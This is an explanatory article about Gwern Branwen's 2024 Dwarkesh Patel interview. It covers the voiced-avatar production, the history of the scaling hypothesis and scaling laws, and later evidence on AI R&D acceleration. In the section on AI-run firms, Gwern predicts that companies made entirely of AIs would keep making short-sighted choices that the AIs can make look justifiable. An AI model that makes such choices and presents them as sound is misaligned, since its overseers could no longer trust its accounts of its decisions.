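# Gwern Branwen's 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel

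## How the interview was made and how listeners took the voice

Gwern Branwen is the pen name of a writer on artificial intelligence, psychology and statistics. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Gwern*, a 96-minute interview with Gwern by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, came out on 13 November 2024. It covers AI and its future, but also Wikipedia, Borges, weight-loss drugs and how to live on very little money. Chris Painter, a friend of Patel's who works on AI safety, spoke Gwern's half of the conversation in Gwern's place, and a computer-generated avatar replaced Painter on screen.

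Branwen, whom most readers call Gwern, publishes long essays at gwern.net and revises some for years. The site's front page lists AI scaling first among the subjects of their best-known writing, ahead of neural networks for poetry and anime, darknet markets and Bitcoin. AI scaling is also the main reason Patel wanted the interview. Gwern argued in a 2020 essay that AI would keep improving as developers built larger models and trained them on more data. Patel told Gwern on the podcast that hardly anyone outside OpenAI had such a detailed picture at the time.

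Patel's standing helps explain why the episode found an audience. The Economist wrote in 2025 that he "rose from nowhere to become Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster" (quoted in Wikipedia, *Dwarkesh Patel*), and Time put him on its 2024 list of the hundred most influential people in AI. He and Gavin Leech turned parts of his interviews into a book, *The Scaling Era* (2025). Patel is not neutral on the subject, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he defended his expectation that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, will arrive by 2030.

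Branwen and Patel use technical terms that they seldom define. A neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers, its **parameters**. During training, software measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. **Compute** is the amount of calculation used to train a model or to run it afterwards.

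The first and largest stage of training a large language model (LLM) is **pretraining**, in which the model learns to predict the next word from the words so far. Developers can follow this with **reinforcement learning** (RL), which rewards the model for the results of its actions instead of training it to imitate examples. A model that writes software might be rewarded when the software passes a test, whether or not the code resembles anything a person wrote. **AGI**, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. "Scaling" means increasing compute, data and parameters together.

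### From a private talk to a performed episode

Gwern Branwen's *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* gives the fuller of the two accounts of how the episode came about. Gwern had met Patel at a private conference, liked him and stayed in touch. Patel was interviewing more and more people connected with scaling, and Gwern wanted to put their own small part of that story on record. They also thought Patel's AI interviews were the best around, and readers kept telling them to go on a podcast. Gwern let Patel ask about anything, including growing up with a hearing impairment, on the condition that he publish no audio or video, only a transcript that Gwern could later host as well.

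Gwern and Patel talked in person for several hours in August 2024, during Gwern's trip to the San Francisco Bay Area. The interview came to more than 15,000 words, which shocked Gwern a little. Together they prepared a transcript, moving some questions, cutting padding and adding links. Even the earliest published text is therefore edited, and its topics may not appear in the order they were discussed.

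Patel then asked to make a video anyway. Gwern gathered that Patel's podcast viewers and transcript readers hardly overlap, so a text alone would have missed most of Patel's audience. Several attempts with voice actors, computer graphics services and synthetic voices failed. Patel eventually decided to re-enact the interview with Painter playing Gwern, then cover Painter with an avatar. He chose a friend because he expected better chemistry. Gwern found the plan hilarious but was unsure it was wise, and Patel went ahead with it.

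The solution served the purpose of Gwern's condition, since nobody outside the room has heard Gwern's half of the original conversation. It also means that Patel's half is a performance, because the questions and surprise that listeners hear come from a second run through material he already knew.

Patel gives a shorter account in the notes to the episode, *Gwern*. He says he proposed an in-person interview with a voice-over by Painter, and Gwern was amused enough to agree. Patel makes the voice-over part of his original offer, while Gwern says it came after a text-only agreement and several failed experiments. Gwern's order is more believable, because Patel would have had little reason to try out actors and synthetic voices if he had already cast Painter.

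Chris Painter, who voiced Gwern's answers, works in AI and is not an actor, so he was in a position to understand what Gwern said about neural networks. According to *Chris Painter*, a staff profile by METR, he is president of METR, an organisation that assesses the abilities and risks of advanced AI models. He leads its dealings with governments and AI labs and has helped to shape the safety policies that the labs publish for their most capable systems. Earlier he held a fellowship at the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The profile dates from 2026, so his title may have been different when he recorded the episode.

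Branwen went back to plain text, with no avatar, for their next interview of this kind. In November 2025, the writer Adam Mastroianni interviewed them in front of about a dozen people at Inkhaven, a month-long gathering of writers. Branwen recorded the session, had a commercial service transcribe it, and edited the transcript for gwern.net.

### Why Gwern keeps their voice and face private

Some of the reasons concern safety. In the production history, Gwern mentions past attacks on themself or their family, and long-term trends in cybersecurity. They do not elaborate on the trends, but they plausibly mean that future voice-matching or voice-cloning software could be used on any public recording. They were blunter in the interview, saying they had benefited a good deal from strangers being unable to mail heroin to their home or "SWAT" them (make a false emergency call so that armed police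 raid the house).

Another reason for the text-only condition is how Gwern sounds. Gwern has been hearing-impaired since birth, and told Patel that this had left them with an accent that people take for a foreign one. They also mispronounce words that they have met only in books. "I have no confidence that I sound good," they said of podcasts, or at least not nearly as good as they write. Conversation is also hard, because a person who needs an extra second to work out what someone has said will keep joining in after somebody else has started talking. An edited transcript removes both problems, which seems at least as strong a motive for the condition as the fear of attack, though Gwern puts privacy first in their own history of the production.

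Gwern said the biggest benefit of anonymity "is just that you get a hearing at all." Readers who know a writer's background can dismiss the writer on that basis alone, but those who don't have to read at least a little first.

It is doubtful how far this holds for Gwern today, partly because of Gwern's own remarks. Near the end of the interview, Patel asked about the parasocial relationships, or one-sided attachments, that people form with them. Gwern said they would like to be a kind of mentor who prompts others to read and write for themselves, but feared that quite a few readers see either a guru who can do no wrong or a malicious devil figure. People evidently project onto a writer even when they can't see the writer's face. Not seeing it may delay the projection until they have read something, which is a smaller benefit than Gwern described at the start, but still a real one for an unknown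 writer.

Patel called Gwern an "anonymous writer" in his title and a "pseudonymous researcher" in his episode notes. The second term is accurate, because Gwern writes under a lasting invented name. Readers can therefore connect one text with another, credit Gwern with having been right about scaling in 2020, and hold them to what they predicted in 2024, none of which would be possible if the work were unsigned. But the name's reputation also meant that many listeners probably had an opinion about Gwern before they heard the interview.

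### Two transcripts and a recording

Patel published a transcript of the interview with the episode. Gwern put a copy on gwern.net, with links, and later added to it. Most of the additions are in square brackets, and some are substantial, so anyone quoting the interview has to choose which version to use.

One addition to the gwern.net version of the interview is a comparison about intelligence that Gwern did not make in 2024. In the interview, Gwern described intelligence as a search through a great many small programs, with no master algorithm behind them. Patel objected that his smart friends seemed to have more general horsepower, not a longer list of tricks. Gwern replied that smarter people simply have more compute, so they can search through more programs for longer. Patel's transcript then moves on to brains, but the gwern.net version first has a paragraph, beginning "An example I'd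 give now", about graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train neural networks. Gwern writes that people can train far smarter networks on new GPUs than on old ones, yet a new GPU contains no special algorithm that an old one lacks. It only multiplies more numbers faster, and the old chips could run the finished network with exactly the same results, given enough time. The comparison makes the argument much easier to follow.

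Brackets do not mark every change in the gwern.net version. In Patel's transcript, Gwern expects companies made up entirely of AIs to keep making "myopic choices"; the gwern.net version also describes the choices as "justifiable". This small edit changes the meaning, since it suggests that the AIs will be able to defend each bad decision. Patel's transcript is the better source for Gwern's views in 2024.

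The audio is the third and loosest version of the interview. In the automatic transcript that accompanies the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Gwern Branwen* (2024) on a podcast app, Painter's answers often include "I think", "kind of" and "like". These phrases are mostly harmless, but they occasionally change the strength of a claim. In Patel's text, Gwern flatly denies that there is any spot in the brain where an injury would wipe out fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems: "This doesn't exist." Painter says that "it'll turn out that, you know, this doesn't exist", which predicts what scientists will find. He may have improvised the softer wording or worked from an earlier draft that still had Gwern's own hedges, so the recording is poor evidence of how sure Gwern was.

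### What listeners made of the voice

Many people thought Painter's voice was AI-generated, and Branwen recalls that a fair number of viewers criticised it as unconvincing and robotic. Branwen occasionally passed this on to Painter, who responded by making himself a T-shirt that read "I AM NOT GWERN."

Patel opens the episode by telling viewers that he and his team created an avatar, then says, "This isn't his voice. This isn't his face. But these are his words." He does not say whose voice it is. Painter's name appears in the written notes, which someone watching a clip may never see, so a viewer who had just heard about an artificial face had good reason to assume, wrongly, that the voice was artificial too. Painter was also speaking words that two people had already tidied up for print, which probably added to the confusion.

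On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, some commenters found the combination of voice and avatar uncanny, while others thought it natural. A more serious complaint was that an actor's emphasis could mislead, because listeners use stress and tone to judge what a speaker means, and here both were Painter's. His softened line about the brain supports the complaint, and there the words changed along with the delivery. The text Gwern had approved lets each reader decide how seriously to take a line, but a performer has to make that decision for every listener, as with Gwern's joke about nanobots eating them alive while they are still choosing between essays.

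Patel (2024) posted the video on YouTube as *Gwern* on the day of release. It had about 148,400 views by June 2026, which doesn't include listens in podcast apps. Someone also posted a link titled *Gwern Branwen interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk where Gwern commented before they had a website, but the post had no replies by June 2026.

Forum comments show only what some of the audience thought. People who find a voice irritating are probably more likely to post about it than people who soon stop noticing it.

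Gwern writes that the episode did very well, that Patel's viewers seemed to love it, and that everyone who mentioned it to Gwern was positive. An appeal for donations at the end also brought in far more than Gwern had expected. In mid-2026, somebody reposted clips on Twitter, and most of the comments were extremely negative. Gwern wonders whether opinion has changed, but the two groups were not comparable. People who tell a writer they enjoyed an interview mostly like the writer already, whereas the clips reached strangers, many of whom had probably never heard of Gwern and had only an odd-looking avatar to go on. Opinion may still have changed, since viewers in 2026 had seen far more AI-made video than viewers in 2024 and might be quicker to resent anything that resembled it.

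## How Gwern came to believe in scaling

The **scaling hypothesis** is the claim that enlarging simple neural networks, with more data and compute, is enough to produce increasingly general intelligence. Gwern became known in AI for defending it, but told Patel that they had at first thought the idea behind it ludicrous. They came across that idea in the mid-2000s in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Both argued that researchers would discover the right kind of neural network once computers matched the brain's power, and that AI would make almost no progress before then.

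The argument depends on an estimate of how much computation a brain performs. Moravec extrapolated his from the retina, according to AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated*, which warns that nobody knows how much of the brain's activity counts as computation. He then asked when that much computing power would become cheap. As Gwern recounts in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Moravec wrote in 1998 that affordable machines would be somewhere between a lizard and a mouse in the 2010s and rival a human in the 2020s.

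Gwern doubted that faster hardware would lead to intelligence. They assumed that finding the right algorithms would take deep mathematical insight, and could not see why a fast computer would produce them.

### Legg's dates and the years of watching

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, kept extending these trends on his blog, and Gwern followed him closely. Gwern remembers Legg predicting a first generalist system around 2019, human-like agents around 2025 and AGI by 2030.

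Legg's own forecasts roughly match this. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, posted at the end of 2009, Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as his average, with a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. Two years later he added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, which explains the 2019 date. Gwern seems to have split Legg's single forecast of human-level AI into two stages, agents first and AGI afterwards. Gwern had certainly read the 2009 post, because they commented under it that they had logged its forecast of supercomputer speeds on a prediction-tracking site.

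Gwern also makes Legg sound more like Moravec than he was. Legg thought that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms, though more compute would help them search. Part of this middle position was close to what Gwern believed at the time. Legg has hardly changed his predicted date for AGI since. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defines minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

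DanNet (2011) and AlexNet (2012), two neural networks that did unusually well at recognising images, first gave Gwern reason to reconsider. A graduate student trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Gwern wondered whether their success was isolated or the start of what Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg had predicted, and kept reading. Datasets and models grew, researchers moved from one GPU to two and eventually to eight, and almost every day somebody applied the same kind of image network to a new problem. Gwern describes this as a slow drip of evidence with no moment of revelation.

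Gwern's writing from before GPT-3 supports that account. In *2019 News*, an annual newsletter, they called scaling the theme of the year and wrote that it looked more likely every year that AGI could come from training a very large number of simple units on a wide variety of tasks. They were more guarded in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for the same newsletter, where they recalled coming to see only a "nontrivial possibility" that improved versions of existing networks would scale to human level.

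### GPT-3 as a test

Gwern told Patel that OpenAI's first GPT model had impressed them by developing a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Gwern appears to have confused two systems, since OpenAI reported that neuron in an earlier network. They had already made the same mistake in the 2020 essay, and it doesn't affect their argument. GPT-2 (2019) shook them more, because it could summarise a text when prompted to.

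GPT-3 came out in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Gwern regarded it as the crucial test of scaling. If scaling worked, the extra size alone should have made GPT-3 far better than GPT-2; otherwise, GPT-3 should have been unimpressive. The test also covered language in general, so nobody could attribute a success to the peculiarities of a narrow task such as Go.

A chart near the start of the GPT-3 paper convinced Gwern. It showed **few-shot learning**, which means doing a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt, without further training. A user might type three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, and the model would supply the French. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, and had not designed it to learn this way.

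Many people read the same paper and drew the opposite conclusion. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalls a lot of scoffing at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains on benchmarks. Commenters on Twitter pointed out that GPT-3 did not even hold the record on many of them. This made Gwern angry enough to write the essay.

Gwern had the better comparison for their question. A specialised system's higher score shows that specialisation works, but not whether a larger GPT would catch up. Some critics made the stronger point that, on some individual tasks, the few-shot scores had almost stopped rising by the time the model reached full size. Gwern's test also had no agreed passing score. In the essay, Gwern demanded that sceptics name the number that would change their minds, but Gwern doesn't appear to have published such a number for GPT-3 beforehand.

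The result could still have proved Gwern wrong. They admit in the essay that they had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters and thought the gains from size were already starting to shrink.

### What Gwern argued in 2020

The essay began as a section of *May 2020 News* (2020), Gwern's monthly newsletter. It mainly argues that GPT-3 had shown no sign of a limit to scaling, so developers should expect much larger models to be much better. By the estimate Gwern used, GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train, which was a lot for a university laboratory but trivial compared with the cost of a particle accelerator. Gwern thought models with trillions of parameters were already affordable.

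Gwern also tried to explain why predicting text should produce anything like understanding. A model first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words occur together. These easy lessons remove most of its errors. To reduce the remaining errors, it must learn things such as that water in a freezer turns to ice, or that a character who died ten sentences ago cannot speak. Gwern therefore argued that the last small gains in prediction demand the most intelligence.

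Gwern acknowledged that this argument shows that a perfect predictor would have to understand a great deal, but not that anyone could train one. The necessary text might not exist, or the model might use up all its capacity memorising facts. Gwern wrote that the argument had never convinced them on its own, and that GPT-3's results made it more credible.

### What a scaling law predicts

A **scaling law** is a measured pattern in which a model's error falls predictably as compute, data or parameters grow. Gwern relied on the laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in January 2020. This error, called the loss, is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. If it assigns that piece of text a probability *p*, its loss on the piece is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over a large sample.

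Kaplan's team found that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. These returns are small but regular enough for a company to plan around.

Gwern used a slightly different version from the GPT-3 paper, in which the loss is 2.57 × C^−0.048. *C* is compute in petaflop/s-days, and one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 18%. A thousand times more compute would lower the loss to about 1.24 and raise that probability to 29%.

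Gwern mistakenly wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. They had calculated GPT-2's figure with logarithms to base 2, while the GPT-3 formula uses natural logarithms. On the same scale, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by roughly a quarter. The correction helps their case for scaling, because the next thousandfold increase in compute would cut the loss by 28%, slightly more than the step that had just produced few-shot learning.

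DeepMind researchers revised the scaling laws in 2022. Kaplan's team had recommended spending most extra compute on parameters, but DeepMind found that parameters and training text should grow in about equal proportion. Its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla beat the company's 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same training compute, because it had learned from more than four times as much text. DeepMind's formula also includes a minimum loss, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The revision didn't contradict Gwern's general claim, but it weakened the case for measuring progress in parameters, which was common in 2020 and which his essay also did.

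None of these laws predicts which abilities a model will have. Gwern gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he", or "she", likes sweet things. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but a model that always gets it right gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses, so an important ability can make almost no difference to the average. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a study of how eight sizes of GPT-3 did on various benchmarks, likewise says that its projections for those tasks cannot be read directly off the scaling laws. Gwern wrote in the essay that they didn't know what a larger model would learn and knew of nobody who did.

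### Why others missed it

Patel asked why people writing bestselling books about AI in 2020 had overlooked language models and scaling laws. Gwern replied that most of them had not read the relevant results. One was a 2017 paper from the Chinese company Baidu, which Gwern said showed scaling laws continuing practically forever. No finite set of experiments can show that, but such a regularity, published three years before GPT-3, deserved more attention than Gwern says it got. Another was BigGAN, an image generator that Gwern says handled 300 million images easily. Gwern added that some people in 2024 still believed such systems could not scale past millions of images, because they had never heard of this result.

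Gwern's third example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for Go and chess. Gwern said that DeepMind had used an automatic search to tune its settings and noticed that better models needed to look ahead through possible moves less and less. Only a company that could afford to train many versions would have discovered this. The 2020 essay already cites both the Baidu paper and BigGAN's use of the larger image collection, so Gwern did not assemble all of these examples in hindsight.

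They also blamed the way researchers write papers, which usually present an idea as the product of insight and leave out the failed attempts. Researchers know how much luck and trial and error went into their own work, but assume that other labs succeeded by thinking harder. So they undervalue compute, which determines how many attempts anyone can make.

The essay gives an example from Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who tried to train a neural network as a graduate student at Berkeley in about 1981. He and his friends ran it overnight and for another day, then gave up and returned to other methods. Gwern estimates that a 2020 GPU could do the same amount of calculation in under a millisecond, so a student with one could have tried thousands of variations in a morning.

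ResNets are networks with shortcuts that carry information past some of their layers, which makes very deep networks easier to train. They transformed the field in 2015, but Gwern told Patel that somebody had published them in 1988, and that they worked, but at too small a scale to be useful. If Gwern is right, the field had the idea 27 years before it could show that it mattered.

Gwern extends this argument in the 2019 draft and is more sympathetic to the sceptics. Researchers needed large computers to discover which networks worked, but nobody would give them access without a working network to show. Meanwhile, methods with human knowledge built in did better on small machines, so the approach that eventually won looked like the worst one. Gwern could not name a graph that should have convinced researchers in the 1990s. On this account, it was reasonable to doubt Moravec for a long time,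 and the failure was to keep doubting him after 2012, when the graphs existed.

### Intelligence as search

Gwern told Patel that the success of scaling points to a general theory that all intelligence is search over Turing machines. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, which follows a fixed table of rules. For any calculation an ordinary computer can do, there is a Turing machine that can do it, so the term here means little more than "program". In Gwern's theory, a brain or neural network learns by searching for programs that solve the problems it has met, and scaling lets it search through more and longer programs.

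Addition shows how this might work. A network trained on only a few sums can memorise the answers. As the number of examples grows, the list of answers becomes enormous, and at some point a short program that actually adds is the simpler way to get them right. Gwern used this example in 2020 to explain why large models trained on varied data stop memorising and start to generalise. Gwern told Patel that a large network is a collection of many such small solutions, which is why engineers can usually extract a small model that does one task equally well. Gwern later added in a note to the gwern.net transcript that the continuing success of ever smaller language models should therefore be less surprising.

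Patel objects that his clever friends have a general horsepower, which suggests that there is a master algorithm after all. Gwern replies that such people just have more compute to search with. His reply explains why someone who is good at one kind of problem is often good at others, since every search uses the same resources.

Gwern's claim does not remove the master algorithm, though, because something has to do the searching. In a neural network, a single general procedure does this by adjusting the parameters to reduce error. The claim is more convincing about what a mind has learned than about how it learns. It also fits awkwardly with the 2020 essay, where Gwern argued that training on enough varied tasks pushes a model towards "more generic algorithms" for learning new tasks.

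Patel also asked why, if intelligence is so valuable, evolution took so long to produce it. Gwern replied that genes can give an animal a small program from birth, so it doesn't have to spend days learning it. He said general learning is worthwhile only where conditions change and the animal lives long enough to benefit.

### How much foresight it was

Gwern's recollection in 2024 mostly agrees with what they wrote at the time. The main difference is that the interview makes it sound as if GPT-3 convinced them, while the newsletter for 2019 shows that they were already mostly convinced. Gwern also kept revising the essay after May 2020, so not all of it dates from that month. One passage describes the situation in October of that year.

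The interview also leaves out a failed forecast. Gwern understood the technology better than how competitors would react to it, and wrote in the essay that few organisations were likely to change their approach because of GPT-3, much less start an arms race. They thought Google's AI laboratories had the money and the people but not the conviction. In October 2025 they added the note "Roughly, yes" beside the question of whether GPT-3 would set off such a race.

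Gwern credits several people with seeing scaling earlier, including Moravec, Legg, the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who were at OpenAI when it built GPT-3. Sutskever and Amodei had the stronger claim to foresight, because they helped commit OpenAI to the idea before anyone knew the result. Gwern's contribution was to recognise what the result meant within months, explain it in public and say what should follow.

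Some commenters on Hacker News objected that one correct forecaster among many proves little, because with enough people guessing, somebody will be right by luck, and podcasters will invite that person. This objection would be decisive if Gwern had only answered a single yes-or-no question. But Gwern also gave a mechanism, which implied that larger models would keep improving and would pick up abilities nobody had designed. Both happened, which makes luck a less likely explanation without ruling it out.

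The objection applies to Legg too. Carl Shulman, commenting on Legg's 2009 post, asked how Legg could be so confident when other experts disagreed, and mentioned Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. A reader in 2009 had no obvious way to tell which of them to believe.

Another complaint on Hacker News was that Gwern had once misclassified a formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules. Computer scientists classify these languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. The mistake is a reason to be careful with Gwern's theory of intelligence, which borrows from the same branch of computer science, but it has little bearing on whether Gwern read the trend in AI correctly. The confusion over logarithms is more relevant because it occurs in the essay itself, but correcting it doesn't change the essay's conclusion.

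## What Gwern predicted in 2024 and what has happened since

Between 2005 and 2010, Gwern expected AGI to arrive well after 2050. They thought they might live to see it, but weren't sure. They told Patel that after DanNet and AlexNet, their **timeline**, or estimate of when AGI will arrive, "just kept dropping at a rate of like 2 years per year". By 2024 they were using 2028 as a date for personal planning.

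These figures roughly agree. A forecast that moved two years earlier every year from 2012 to 2024 would have moved 24 years in total, for example from 2052 to 2028. "Well past 2050" suggests a later starting point, so either Gwern's timeline shortened a little faster than they remembered or 2028 was earlier than their real best guess.

Such a steady fall also counts slightly against Gwern as a forecaster, because someone who expects next year's evidence to bring the date forward should bring it forward now. Gwern worried about the opposite mistake. They thought people made too much of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. When big reinforcement learning projects, including one that mastered the video game Dota 2, then led to little outside games, Gwern suspected that their own timeline had become too short, until the GPT models ended that doubt.

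### Planning for 2028

Gwern called 2028 "the Anthropic timeline" without saying where it came from. Anthropic's official forecast, published after the interview, is earlier. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, a higher standard than most definitions of AGI. The article, from late 2025, gives the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. Under the test it proposes, the forecast will clearly have failed if, by July 2027, AI obviously cannot automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote white-collar jobs.

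Gwern's own date has not yet come, but it looks less extreme than it did in 2024. In autumn 2026, METR studied confidential data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. As Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures and found that AI might do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027.

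In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson moved strongly towards shorter timelines because AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. He was less sure that full automation would lead to runaway progress, since researchers might still run short of compute for experiments. Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

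Gwern had a practical reason for choosing an early date. If AGI is about three years away, there is little point in spending months on something it could soon do in an afternoon. A person can write down what they want, why it would be good and how to do it, then leave the work for later. If AGI doesn't arrive, they can use the description to do the project themselves. Gwern thought being wrong would do little harm, since most people wouldn't have finished many projects in those three years anyway.

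This works well for a writer with more ideas than time, but less well for anything that has to start early, such as a degree or a long experiment, because describing a ten-year study doesn't shorten it. However, Gwern offered 2028 only as a starting point for their own plans.

Patel noticed that this seemed to imply an AI could write a Gwern-quality essay within two or three years. Gwern avoided giving a date but said such an essay might not require AGI, because many of their possible essays were already mostly done, in pieces, across their existing work.

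### How models learned to act

Patel asked why models that could write all the code a software engineer writes could not do the engineer's job for eight hours a day. Gwern answered that almost nobody had trained them to. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, but LLMs had learned from web pages, which mostly record the results of people's actions and leave out the steps. A proper RL setup would record each situation, the action taken, its result and the reward. Gwern gave DeepMind's Gato as an example of a system trained this way.

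Gwern regarded the weak agents of 2024 as a good sign. Models trained only to imitate text could already control robots and write whole programs some of the time, which Gwern said would have astonished people ten years earlier. Gwern reasoned that if models picked up that much by accident, deliberate training should add a lot.

They expected this to take only a little RL on top of pretraining, an idea they credited to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who compared RL to the cherry on a cake. The reason is that it is much more efficient for a model to learn most things from text first and then use rewards to direct that knowledge towards a goal. In pretraining, the model gets a correction after every piece of text it predicts, while in RL it may work through a long task and receive a single score at the end, which doesn't show which step went wrong.

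Branwen later added a note to the gwern.net transcript saying that laboratories had since begun "real RL training" and that it still depended on powerful pretrained models. His forecast was right about the method, but he may have underestimated the amount when he said "a little bit" of RL. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that companies now appeared to use more compute for RL than for pretraining. He based this on what people said on Twitter, so it is weak evidence. Even if he is right, pretraining may still supply most of the models' knowledge.

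METR measures the improvement in agents by their "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. Chris Painter, who voiced Gwern in the episode, co-wrote the paper. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks, and estimates that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. The increase since March 2025 is nearly five doublings in twenty months.

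Forecasters had expected fast progress, though not always this fast. Redwood Research extended METR's earlier trend to 16 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra guessed 24 hours, but within two months decided that this was much too cautious because a new model had already reached about 12 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The uncertainty range for that estimate was 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. The November figure is close to Cotra's original guess, but the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

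A model with a time horizon of 27 hours cannot necessarily work unsupervised at a company for three working days. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than the tasks models managed in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times longer than those at Google. Benchmark tasks are self-contained and have a clear way to check the answer, two features that much office work lacks. Gwern was right that models would learn to act once developers trained them to, but Patel's question about the eight-hour engineer still has no simple answer.

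### Whether the age of scaling ended

Sutskever also told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that 2026 would begin another age of research. He expected a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what AI could do. He was puzzled that models did well on tests but poorly in practical use, and he thought they generalised badly. This was a more serious challenge to Gwern than most, because Gwern names Sutskever among the few people who saw scaling coming.

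Progress did not slow in 2026, although this could be read as a prediction that it would. METR's time horizons grew faster, and Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before. Greater scale was still helping. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

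But Sutskever may have been right that research would matter more. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI helping with research, and Davidson thinks some of it happened because new gains were easier to find, especially through RL. Labs changed their methods and their scale at the same time, so the 2026 results cannot show what greater scale alone would have achieved. The results support Gwern's general expectation of rapid progress more than the strict scaling hypothesis. Naam's figures also suggest that the gap between tests and practical work, which puzzled Sutskever, still exists.

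### The firm with one human at the top

Gwern expected companies to automate from the bottom up, because managers would find it easier to replace junior work first and move upwards, until a few human executives oversaw a firm of AIs. Gwern thought any advantage people kept would be in long-term vision, and imagined someone like Steve Jobs at the head of a pyramid of AIs, accepting some of their proposals and rejecting others. Gwern expected firms led this way to beat firms with no people, which would keep making short-sighted choices.

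Gwern suggested that the AI part of the firm could be built from copied teams. Because a company can copy a model exactly, it could also copy a whole team that works well together, perhaps a programmer, a manager and a lawyer. It could then make random changes to each copy and keep the best one. Nobody would have to know why that team succeeded, just as people often can't explain why one office works better than another.

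Anthropic's own figures fit the first part of this forecast. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). But in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led only 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

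Decrypt reported that AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress. But a month later, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

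The two companies measured different things, so a model could need help with most of its code changes and still lead a quarter of the research. At both, people direct most of the work while AI does most of the typing, as Gwern expected at this stage. The growth from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests this stage may not last long.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined why a large increase in code need not produce an equal increase in research. If engineers spend half their time coding and half on other work they cannot skip, even instant coding could at most double their output. One commenter on Kwa's argument wrote that their team could now test product ideas much more easily but found good ones about as often as before. The ability to find good ideas is close to what Gwern meant by taste.

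METR's November tests support the same idea. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL works best when software can check the answer, and a choice of research direction is much harder to check because its value may take years to appear. Gwern gave nearly the same reason for expecting AIs to be short-sighted. This explains a present weakness, but developers may find better ways to reward judgment.

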